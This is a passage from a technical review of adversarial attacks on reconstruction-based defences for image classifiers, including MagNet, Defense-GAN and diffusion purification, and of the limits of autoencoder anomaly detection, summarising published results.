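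Their alternative to a weighted sum changes the image to fool the classifier until it gives the target label, then to evade the detector, switching back whenever the label is lost. A second version also removes from each step the part that would undo progress on the other goal. The attack broke four published detectors that had not been broken before. In the original evaluation of one of them, attackers succeeded 2% of the time. The new attack succeeded almost every time within the same distortion limit, even with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. None of the four was a reconstruction gate, but the problem with weighted sums applies to any differentiable score.

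In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested a reconstruction gate against an attack they designed for it. The gate reconstructs the image from the classifier's internal features and rejects it if the ℓ2 error is above the 95th percentile for clean images. They compared a capsule network, whose neurons work in groups that describe a feature's presence and pose, with two ordinary convolutional networks. In the capsule network and one of the convolutional networks, the reconstruction uses only the features for the predicted class.

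A standard attack that ignored the gate made the three networks give the target label for 86% to 100% of MNIST digits, but the gate caught essentially all of the attacked images. The adaptive attack alternated between a step towards the target label and a step that lowered the reconstruction error. It produced the target label and passed the gate for 33.7% of digits with the capsule network, and for 68.1% and 71.2% with the other two. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, the figures were 79.2%, 97.9% and 99.3%. Qin and colleagues tried combining the two objectives in a weighted sum, which was weaker than alternating, as expected from Bryniarski and colleagues' argument.

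These rates somewhat overstate the capsule network's failures, because many of the images that fooled it had come to look like the target class. If an altered house number now looks like a 0, a gate that accepts it and a classifier that labels it 0 are arguably both correct. With the convolutional networks, Qin and colleagues found that the images mostly kept their original appearance.

### A cleaning network that makes the attack worse

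Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, relied on cleaning alone, without a detector. They trained a network to turn FGSM examples back into the original images. Its training penalised squared pixel differences and rewarded outputs that a second network could not distinguish from clean images. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, cleaning reduced the classifier's error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and to 30.5% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had complete access only to the classifier and did not account for the cleaning network when creating the examples, although Shen and colleagues described the attacker as white-box.

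Carlini and Wagner treated APE-GAN's cleaning network as the classifier's first layers and ran their usual attack, which succeeded every time. The mean ℓ2 distance between original and adversarial images was 2.17 on MNIST, compared with 2.04 without the defence, and 0.72 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.43. They put the gain in robustness from APE-GAN, MagNet and a third defence at roughly 30% each, but for APE-GAN the distance increased by 6% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10.

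To find out why the defence failed, they measured the average distance between the adversarial images and the originals before and after cleaning. Cleaning increased it from 4.3 to 5.8. The paper doesn't say which dataset these distances come from, and both are well above its other averages, so the comparison between them matters more than their size. Cleaning also darkened faint lines that the attack had added. The network had learned to correct FGSM examples but had not been trained on this different kind of perturbation. There was already some sign of this problem in Shen and colleagues' own results on MNIST, where raising the FGSM budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the error rate from 2.8% to 21.0%.

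By the triangle inequality, the cleaned images must have been at least 1.5 from the adversarial ones on average, so a gate on that distance might have caught some of the adversarial images. The attack was not designed to keep this distance small, but an attacker facing a gate would add a term such as ℓ_d to do so.

### Getting past MagNet without knowing it is there

An attacker can often evade MagNet without knowing about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, built adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and then submitted them to MagNet. Their attack adds β‖x′ − x‖₁ to Carlini and Wagner's usual objective. At each step it cancels any pixel change smaller than β and shrinks the others by β, which leaves fewer and sharper changes.

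About 90% of these examples got past MagNet on MNIST, compared with at most 10% from the ordinary ℓ2 attack at any strength Lu and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10 the figures were about 80% and 52%. The MNIST comparison is stronger evidence because Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance. Their copy let through about half of the ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, so it was clearly weaker than the one Meng and Chen described.

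The successful ℓ1 examples were also farther from the originals in ℓ2 distance, at about 2.8 on MNIST compared with 1.5. They may have passed partly because their changes were sparse. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 has an ℓ1 norm of about 78 if it is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, but about 11 if it is spread evenly over 16. If the autoencoder removed either change completely, the ℓ1 detector would measure a much smaller error for the sparse one. Sparsity doesn't explain why the ℓ2 detector missed these examples, and autoencoders trained with an ℓ1 loss were vulnerable too.

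Increasing the autoencoders' size from 3 to 256 filters per layer raised the attack's best success rate to 94.3% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. Adding detectors that compare the classifier's output before and after reconstruction, which MagNet originally used only on CIFAR-10, cut the best success rate on MNIST from 90.2% to 55.6%. These detectors provide some information about how the classifier responds to a change in its input, which reconstruction error alone does not.

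### Detectors of AI-generated images

Two studies from 2026 attacked detectors that use reconstruction error for a different purpose, telling AI-generated images from photographs. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which produce a latent code by gradually removing noise and then decode it with an autoencoder. Their images therefore lie in the decoder's range, and the same autoencoder usually reconstructs them better than it does photographs. AEROBLADE, one such detector, labels an image as generated if its reconstruction error is low. It measures the error with LPIPS, a distance between the features that an image-recognition network computes for two images.

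Demchenko and colleagues tried to make generated images pass as real by raising their reconstruction error. One version of their attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value, and the other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the image and its reconstruction. They tested AEROBLADE and two related detectors, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated and 100 real images, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. By 3/255 or 4/255, the area under the ROC curve had generally fallen to 0.5 or below, no better than guessing. Perturbations made for one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another.

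*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that make photographs pass as generated and generated images pass as photographs. The targets were AEROBLADE and two detectors that feed reconstruction errors to a trained classifier, DIRE and LaRE². The tests covered images from four generators, and each test set had 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. A 100-step white-box attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to almost 0% for every combination of detector and generator. Since half the images were photographs, the attack must have caused nearly all of them to be classified as generated. AEROBLADE only compares an error with a threshold, so the attack had lowered the photographs' errors enough for them to pass as the decoder's own output. With a budget of 1/255, the attack was less effective and AEROBLADE's accuracy was about 20%.

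When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training data, the detectors' accuracy fell to about 50%. Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors were putting every image in the same class. Whether a gate would accept or reject the attacked images depends on which class that is. AEROBLADE classified pure noise as real, which means the noise had a high reconstruction error. If transferred attacks also have a high error, a gate using AEROBLADE's score would reject them.

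Common defences did little. Adding noise to an image and removing it again with a diffusion model left accuracy near 50% in most settings. It also ruined performance on clean images, because it erased the small errors that the detectors rely on. After adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, DIRE's accuracy under attack was 0% for three generators and 3.4% for the fourth. The attack had changed DIRE's error maps by about 90% of their original size, which left little signal to learn from. LaRE² did better, with accuracy between 23% and 90%.

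### Which claim the attacks refute

A detector of generated images flags low reconstruction error, whereas a gate in front of a certified classifier flags high error. Demchenko and colleagues' attack would therefore make a gate reject inputs it should accept. This is a nuisance, or a serious problem if the system has to keep running, but it creates no false guarantee. Jiang and colleagues' attack on photographs is the dangerous one for a gate because it gets inputs accepted.

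Together with the attacks on MagNet, it refutes the idea that a low reconstruction error shows an input is not adversarial, but not the simpler claim that an accepted input is near the generator's range. G(ẑ) is a generated image whatever the attacker did to x′, and the attacker passes the test by moving x′ to within η of one, as the gate measures distance.

None of the classifiers in these experiments had a latent-space certificate. If an invert-and-classify scheme uses a classifier certified on the latent set Z_y, an attacker who alters an image of class y to produce x′ has to steer the inversion to a code outside Z_y, because every reconstruction with a code in Z_y is labeled correctly. A gate that checks only the reconstruction error would not detect this. Against a pass-through gate, the attacker may not need to steer the inversion outside Z_y, because the certificate does not cover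 x′ itself.

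## Attacks on generator inversion

Attackers could send gradients straight through MagNet's autoencoder, but Defense-GAN uses a search instead. An attacker can in principle "unroll" the search by treating all its steps as one very deep network. Samangouei and colleagues tried this with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which fooled their most vulnerable model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5% of the time.

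Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attack was broken, because it had no limit on how much it could change the image. A competent attack without that limit should succeed every time, since it can replace a 3 with a 7, which any working classifier will label 7.

Unrolling probably fails because small effects compound. An early step of the search affects the final code only through all the later steps, each of which multiplies the effect by some factor. Over 200 steps, a factor of 1.05 grows to about 17,000 and a factor of 0.95 shrinks to about 0.00004. A few huge terms can then outweigh the rest of the gradient, which makes it useless for finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. The adversarial examples still exist, but the defence's design makes them hard to find by following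 the gradient. The researchers found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. They broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly.

### Misclassified images inside the range

In their first evaluation of Defense-GAN, which they call A, Athalye and colleagues left the search out. A perfect search returns every generated image unchanged, so any generated image that the classifier gets wrong would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN. To find such images close to a real digit x, they solved

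minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·ℓ(G(z)) over z,

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets how much that matters. The gradient passes through G only once, so nothing explodes or vanishes. They started from the code whose image was closest to x and ran 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image.

The attack succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. These figures are ℓ2 distances divided by 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, so the undivided distances are about 2.1 and 1.45. Even a perfect projection would therefore have required changes only about 46% larger.

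The attacker's images lie exactly on the generator's range, so no threshold on distance to the range can exclude them. Real digits lie some way off it, so even with a perfect search, tightening the threshold would reject every real digit before any of the attacker's images.

Evaluation A looks for codes z at which f(G(z)) is wrong, so it is also a search for counterexamples to a latent-space certificate. Athalye and colleagues' classifier had no certificate, but if it had been certified on a set Z_y, the same search would have found no such codes inside Z_y.

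### Why the real system survived, and how it fell

Athalye and colleagues found that the images from evaluation A did not defeat the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect and returns a code near the attacker's, but not identical to it. An attack that keeps distortion small also tends to stop just past the point where the label changes, so a slight shift in the code can change it back. Suppose a classifier behind the two-pixel generator switches to the wrong label when z exceeds 0.62, and the attacker submits G(0.63). If the search stops at 0.61, the classifier receives G(0.61) and gives the right label.

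Jalal and colleagues saw the same thing with faces. They searched for pairs of latent codes whose CelebA portraits are nearly identical but get different labels from a gender classifier. 93% of the pairs met their limit on closeness, and 57% of those received different labels. None of the images changed the label when run through the whole invert-and-classify scheme. Some pairs also differed in meaningful ways, such as a trace of facial hair, so a different label was not always clearly an error.

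In evaluation B, Athalye and colleagues attacked the real search using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the full search to get the reconstruction, finds the change to the reconstruction that would most increase the classifier's loss, and makes that change to the input, as if the search returned its input unchanged.

The two-pixel generator shows why this crude shortcut can work. If the loss rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), the attacker adds (1, 0) to the input, and a perfect search moves the reconstruction by (0.5, −0.5), which still raises the loss. The remaining (0.5, 0.5) doesn't affect the reconstruction but counts towards the distortion. More of the step is usually wasted when the image has many more pixels than the latent code has numbers. With 784 pixels and 64 latent numbers, a step in a random direction would have only about 29% of its length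 in directions in which the generator's output can move.

BPDA cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, with a distortion of at most 0.0051 for the successful attacks, or about 4.0 in plain ℓ2. Athalye and colleagues attributed the remaining accuracy to the imperfect search, which stopped an attack that would be optimal in theory. Their explanation left open whether imprecise inversion was a real defence.

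Jalal and colleagues showed that it was not. Like evaluation A, their attack searches for a code z whose image is close to x, but it also requires the classifier to mislabel images near that one. At each step they add 100 random perturbations of fixed length σ to G(z) and average the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong label beats the true one. They adjust z to increase this average while keeping G(z) within 0.0051 × 784 ≈ 4.0 of x. An image that passes this test stays misclassified when the inversion search returns something slightly different. The random perturbations simulate the inversion search's errors, so the attack needs no gradient through that search.

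Accuracy fell to 3% when Defense-GAN ran with Athalye and colleagues' settings of 20,000 steps and 20 restarts. The original settings of 200 steps and 10 restarts give reconstructions that vary more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues raised σ from 0.5 to values between 1 and 3.5. Accuracy still fell to 5%, so the extra variation had given almost no protection.

Jalal and colleagues tested Defense-GAN without a rejection threshold, but a threshold probably would not have helped. Their attack images lie exactly in the generator's range, so any reconstruction error comes only from the search for a latent code. A real digit has that error plus its distance from the range. A threshold loose enough to accept most real digits should therefore accept most of the attack images too.

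### How large is a change of 4.0?

Jalal and colleagues describe the attack as a perturbation of 0.0051 per pixel, which understates its size. A change with an ℓ2 norm of 4.0, spread evenly over 784 pixels, alters each one by 4.0/√784, or about 0.14. This is 28 times the stated figure and one seventh of the way from black to white. An attacker could instead use the same norm to turn 16 pixels from black to white.

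This is large by the usual standards for MNIST. Jalal and colleagues used budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 to test their own robust classifiers, and the attack on MagNet needed 2.25 on average. Sixteen white pixels make a stroke two pixels wide and eight long, which could close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9. Some of the attacks counted as successes may therefore have changed the digit itself.

The Defense-GAN paper had claimed robustness to large changes, however. Its FGSM attacks moved each pixel by up to 0.3, which can add up to an ℓ2 norm of 8.4. The 3% result refutes robustness to changes of that overall size, but it does not show how Defense-GAN would perform at a norm of 1.5. Evaluation A is better evidence about small changes because its mean norm was 2.1, but it assumed a perfect search.

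The two papers also describe the distortion figure of 0.0051 differently. Athalye and colleagues report it as the largest distortion among their successful attacks, while Jalal and colleagues call it the average and use it as their own maximum. Either way, the stronger attack, by Jalal and colleagues, did not have a larger distortion budget.

### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences replace the GAN with a diffusion model. Such a model normally starts from pure noise, but DiffPure, from Nie and colleagues, starts from a mixture of the input x and noise,

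x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

and then has the model remove the noise. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, α was about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the attack budget of 8/255 (0.063 on this scale). The noise is meant to drown the attacker's changes while leaving the object recognisable.

DiffPure is often described as projecting an image back onto the set of natural images. Unlike Defense-GAN, however, it does not look for the nearest image its model can produce, has no short latent code to compare with a certified set Z, and gives a different output each time. The model draws at least as many random numbers as the image has pixel values, and a proof would have to cover every possible draw, as with noise added to a GAN. Purifying an input therefore does not bring it under a certificate for a small latent set.

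In early results, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This was more than five percentage points above the best comparable classifier trained on adversarial examples without extra data. On the eyeglasses task, DiffPure kept about 90% accuracy under attack, compared with 10.8% to 75.0% for GAN inversion.

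Storing every denoising step to apply the chain rule takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process. This gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a version of the process with fewer steps. Both tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM-like steps, and averaged the gradient over several random runs (expectation over transformation, or EOT). DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with backpropagation. For GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising, accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024)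 reports 45.83% for DiffPure with gradients through the full process.

BPDA had made both purifiers look strong because it assumes that purification barely changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion, which substantially alters even clean images. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were on average an ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 after.

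By the triangle inequality, the purified images must also have been at least 2.56 from the attacked ones on average, more than twice the size of the attack. A gate that used this distance as its reconstruction error would mostly measure the purifier's noise. Liu and Wei found that the random draws accounted for about 170 times as much output variance as small input changes did, so clean and attacked images probably have similar errors.

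### How much of the robustness was randomness?

Nie and colleagues' own tests had already suggested that randomness was a source of the robustness. When they made the denoising deterministic, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, told the attacker which random numbers the purifier would use. The purifiers lost most of their robustness only when the attacker knew all of the numbers. A purifier that adds noise both before and during denoising kept much of its robustness against an attacker who knew only the numbers used before denoising.

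Liu and Wei measured the effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under a PGD attack was 71.9% when the purifier drew new random numbers and 23.7% when it used the same ones as the attacker. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, fixing the randomness lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. Averaging the attack over random runs closes only part of this gap, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3%. It finds a change that works reasonably well across many draws, but the classifier's input comes from just one.

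The 23.7% accuracy shows how much protection remains when the attacker knows the random numbers. A defender who draws fresh ones for every input doesn't face such an attacker, so the figure doesn't predict accuracy in use. The remaining protection comes from compression. With the random numbers fixed, purification shrank a cloud of altered images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. According to Liu and Wei's analysis, it mainly shrinks changes that point away from natural images and largely preserves those that lead from one natural image to another. The two-pixel generator likewise removes (0.1, 0.1) and keeps (0.1, −0.1).

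Randomness also gives an attacker more chances. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same image. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024, last revised February 2026) combined repeated tests with corrected gradients. They found mistakes in every earlier implementation of exact gradients they examined, including rounding errors that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.

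The table compares results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The classifiers and test images vary, so small differences mean little.

| Evaluation | Attack | What counts as a failure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purification is wrong | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, backpropagation through fewer steps | One purification is wrong | 46.84% |
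| *ADBM* | PGD, full gradients | One purification is wrong | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | One purification is wrong | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Any of 10 is wrong | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | The majority vote of 10 is wrong | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency changes | The majority vote of 128 is wrong | 2.7–3.1% |

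A majority vote helps because an attacker must then fool most of the purifications instead of one. But the low-frequency attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet to zero for all three classifiers, even with a vote. This attack changes neighbouring pixels together so that the purifier's noise is less likely to hide the change. Kassis and colleagues limited it by LPIPS, the feature-based distance that AEROBLADE uses, rather than by ℓ∞, and set the cap at a level where earlier work had found changes hard to notice. The last row therefore does not refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255, although the 17.19% result does if an attacker can try ten times.

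### Newer purifiers and the same old problem

Much like Defense-GAN, MimicDiffusion was reported to be robust and then lost much of its accuracy under a stronger attack. It generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to differentiate through it. Software does not compute these by default, and the original evaluation, which reported 92.67% accuracy under adaptive attack, left them out. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 25.78% with a majority vote. It fell to 2.73% when an input counted as misclassified if any of its 128 purified copies was misclassified.

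Such tests take a lot of computing, which makes weak evaluations more likely. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two high-end graphics cards to cover 64 images, all of which the system had initially classified correctly. After 100 steps, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. Few researchers will test thousands of images when each takes about an hour and a half of computing, but an attacker may need to succeed on only one.

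Two purifiers from 2026 have much better reported results. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the image towards a combination of the diffusion model's outputs at different noise levels. One version also uses a model of what adversarial changes look like. It kept 90.10% accuracy under the low-frequency attack, while two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0.0%. This test used only 64 images, repeated three times.

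The basic version of Wesego and Rooshenas's defence kept 88.27% accuracy under a PGD attack that approximated the gradient with a single step, but 71.09% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole process. The attacks and test sets differed, so the gradients may not explain the whole drop, but the two researchers warn that incomplete gradients can severely inflate results for this kind of defence. The version with the extra model did better, at 87.50% on the full AutoAttack test. It also passed a check that Defense-GAN had failed. Images made to fool a different purifier left accuracy at 94.7%, so they worked less well than a direct attack, as expected if the direct attack was working properly.

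*PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier that looks for an image with a low expected reconstruction error. The same input always produces the same output, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. Accuracy was 69.08% against an attacker who knew everything, including the random seed, compared with 39.16% for the best earlier method. But the attack used only 20 steps of BPDA. When Kassis and colleagues replaced BPDA with exact gradients against DiffPure, accuracy in the any-of-ten test fell from 32.81% to 17.19%. The 69.08% is best read as an upper limit until someone runs the same test with exact gradients.

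## What reconstruction error misses without an attacker

A gate also makes mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. It can accept an image that belongs to no class or reject a good photograph. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that an error score is reliable only if the error exceeds some threshold wherever training data are rarer than some level. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because it lowers the error on the training data without constraining it anywhere else.

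### Generated points between the classes

Any gap between two classes causes trouble for a continuous generator with a connected latent space. A standard illustration is two-moons, a dataset of points in the plane. One class lies on the upper half of a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and the other on the lower half of another circle, (1 − cos θ, 0.5 − sin θ), with θ running from 0 to π. The two half-circles interlock without touching and are 0.5 apart at their closest. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, used this dataset to study invert-and-classify schemes. (They print 1.5 where the formula above has 0.5, presumably by mistake, because the curves would then cross.)

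Suppose a generator G maps codes z₀ and z₁ to points on different moons. As z moves in a straight line from z₀ to z₁, G(z) traces an unbroken curve from one moon to the other. The curve starts nearer to one moon and ends nearer to the other, so some point on it is equally far from both. Since the moons are at least 0.5 apart, that point is at least 0.25 from each. The noise in Jang and colleagues' data has a standard deviation of 0.05, so real data would almost never appear there. Yet the point is in the generator's range, so no threshold on distance to the range can exclude it.

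Jang and colleagues prove a stronger result, about how densely the generator fills the gap. They assume that latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters) and that the data form n_X classes, far apart compared with the noise. For a suitable level λ, the region where the data have density at least λ then splits into at least n_X pieces. If G is continuous and n_Z is smaller than n_X, the corresponding region for generated points has a different number of pieces. Some point then has density at least λ under the generator but less than λ under the data.

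The proof wrongly assumes that G maps the dense part of latent space exactly onto the dense part of its output. A generator also spreads points out wherever it stretches space. In one dimension, for example, a generator can send each percentile of a normal distribution to the same percentile of a distribution with two noisy clusters. This generator is continuous and reproduces both clusters exactly from a single Gaussian, contrary to the theorem. It rises so steeply between the clusters that it almost never produces a point there. However, every continuous generator still has such points in its range, so a gate that measures only distance can wrongly accept them.

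Trained networks are seldom so steep, which may be why the experiments still agree with the theorem. Jang and colleagues trained generators on two-moons, three interlocking spirals and two concentric circles. The class-unaware models had one fewer latent Gaussian than classes, while the class-aware models had one per class, each trained on that class alone. Density plots showed bridges between the classes for the class-unaware models and generally showed separate pieces for the class-aware ones.

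To test invert-and-classify, they moved points a distance of 0.2 off their curves and measured how far each reconstruction was from the original point.

| Dataset | Mean error, class-unaware | Mean error, class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Leaving the points alone would have given an error of 0.2 every time, so class-unaware inversion did more damage than the perturbation on all three datasets. Class-aware inversion was slightly better than doing nothing on two-moons and circles, but worse on the spirals. Some of its advantage over the class-unaware version came from starting the search once in each class, which made it less likely to get stuck on the wrong curve. When Jang and colleagues later gave both versions the same number of starts, the class-aware one still produced visibly better decision boundaries.

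Even a class-aware generator has the in-between points in its range. The density of a Gaussian cluster is never zero, so the latent space is still connected and the straight-line argument applies. Real NVP, the generator in these experiments, is an invertible map from the plane onto itself. Its range is therefore the whole plane, and a gate that searched every code perfectly would accept every input. Class-awareness can help only if the search is limited to codes that are likely under the latent distribution.

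### Anomalies that reconstruct well

An autoencoder can also reproduce inputs far outside its training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, start with linear autoencoders, which have no activation functions. If the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the best linear autoencoder with one latent number encodes a point as the average of its coordinates and decodes that average into two equal coordinates. It therefore reproduces both (0.5, 0.5) and (1000, 1000) exactly. Bouman and Heskes prove that every optimally trained linear autoencoder has zero error at some points arbitrarily far from the data. ReLU networks can behave the same way, because beyond the training data there may be no more neurons to switch on or off, and the network then continues as a linear map.

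Linear autoencoders also reconstruct points in the gaps between normal data. If normal data lie on the horizontal and vertical axes, a linear autoencoder that reproduces (3, 0) and (0, 2) must also reproduce their sum, (3, 2), which is on neither axis. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues call this join blindness in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026). A nonlinear network can avoid it, but training on normal data alone doesn't penalize the network for reconstructing points off the axes.

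Pixel values between 0 and 1 limit how far an image can be from the training data, but Bouman and Heskes found similar failures on MNIST. They trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched that space for codes whose decoded images the network reconstructed well. One of these images resembled none of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a genuine digit was 8.47. For a network trained on 0s and 1s, an image that blended the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a genuine digit was 1.61. In both cases, a threshold low enough to reject the decoded image would also have rejected every genuine digit.

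Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately, so their experiment shows that such images exist but doesn't measure how often one would reach a gate. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and in some runs a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. One such region was harmless because it contained slanted 1s that any reader would accept. But a developer who has only normal data can't tell from a good test result whether a particular autoencoder will fail later.

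Real images from the wrong class can have low errors too. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time. After training on 0s, some images of other digits had lower errors than at least 48% of the genuine 0s. They suggest that such images lie near the surface the autoencoder has learned, but far from the part of it where the training images lie. For example, if the training images for the two-pixel generator G(z) = (z, 1 − z) all had codes between 0.4 and 0.6, the image (0.95, 0.05) would still have zero error despite being unlike any of them.

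Denouden and colleagues therefore added a second measurement, the Mahalanobis distance of an image's code from the average training code. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the latent numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of genuine 8s, reconstruction error alone accepted 99.8% of the other digits, and the combined score accepted 62.5%. The combined score did better for eight of the ten digits, but for 5s the share of wrong digits accepted rose from 27.2% to 65.6%. Results also depended on the size of the latent code. With reconstruction error alone, an autoencoder trained on 2s accepted 47.4% of other digits when the code had four numbers and all of them when it had sixteen.

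Yamaç and colleagues repeated the test with 4s, 5s and 7s as the normal images and the other MNIST digits as the anomalies. The area under the ROC curve was 0.866, and increasing the latent code from two numbers to nine raised it to 0.893. Among the anomalies, handwritten 1s had low errors, perhaps because a 4 or a 7 already contains most of a 1. They then slightly altered normal images during training and penalised the network when its reconstruction stayed close to the altered version. They also added another autoencoder in the latent space and made other changes, which together raised the area to 0.929. On CIFAR-10 their method averaged 0.717, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method they tested. At that average, a random anomaly would still have a lower error than a random normal image about 28% of the time.

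### Good inputs with high errors

Detailed images are harder to reconstruct than plain ones, whatever they show. Yamaç and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder on sharp and blurred video frames. Reconstruction quality was 27.59 dB for the sharp frames and 37.01 dB for the most blurred ones, which means that blurring made the mean squared error almost nine times smaller. Any threshold loose enough to accept typical sharp frames would also accept the blurred ones. Across seven blur settings, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.133, far below chance, because sharp frames had higher reconstruction error and were therefore ranked as more anomalous than blurred ones.

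A more faithful autoencoder doesn't solve this. The plain autoencoder reproduced sharp and blurred frames almost equally well, at 63.04 and 62.72 decibels, and its area under the curve for detecting blur was 0.568, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The version trained with the penalty reached 0.889, but its training had included artificial blur, though not the realistic motion blur in the test.

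Reconstruction error also varies widely among normal inputs. Across the 6,522 real stellar spectra in *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026), the 99th percentile of the squared error is about six times the median. In *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the largest error on galaxy images kept out of training is about ten times the median, and the reconstructions blur or miss fainter sources. A gate that has to accept 99% of the stellar spectra therefore needs a threshold about six times the median squared error, so a typical spectrum can change a lot before the gate rejects it.

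The 1% of inputs above the threshold differ systematically from the rest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 calibration images show people on crutches. A gate set to reject at most 1% of clean images can reject all ten and still meet its target. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because it limits the false-alarm rate over all inputs together, not for each kind of input.

GANs make the problem worse because they can leave out whole kinds of training image, which is called mode dropping or mode collapse. One explanation, from *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), is that training penalises implausible images heavily and missing ones only mildly. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured the omissions by using a network to label every pixel in 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images as one of 336 object types. A generator trained on photographs of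 churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

They then reconstructed real photographs containing these objects. Inverting the whole generator was too hard, so they inverted only its later layers. The later layers can produce anything the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an object, neither can the whole generator. In the reconstructions, large human figures were missing entirely rather than distorted or blurred.

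*Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) shows how mode dropping affects reconstruction error. On 50,000 scene photographs, the average LPIPS distance between a photograph and its reconstruction was 0.528 for an ordinary GAN and 0.433 for one designed to produce more varied images. Both errors were high even though the photographs were training images.

Whether a gate reacts to a missing object depends largely on the object's size. Suppose the reconstruction of a 256×256 colour photograph is off by 0.05 in every channel of every pixel, which gives an ℓ2 error of about 22. If the reconstruction also omits a person who covers 10% of the picture and differs from the background by 0.3, the error rises to about 47, and the gate may reject a legitimate photograph. If the person covers only 0.5%, the error rises to about 24. The gate then probably accepts the photograph, and an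 invert-and-classify scheme gives the classifier a scene with nobody in it.

### Proofs about the error itself

An upper bound on the error over normal inputs would rule out wrong rejections, and a lower bound over anomalies would rule out wrong acceptances. Böing, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, worked on the upper bound. For an autoencoder ae and a region A that the user chooses, they define the worst-case error as

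sup { dist(x, ae(x)) : x in A },

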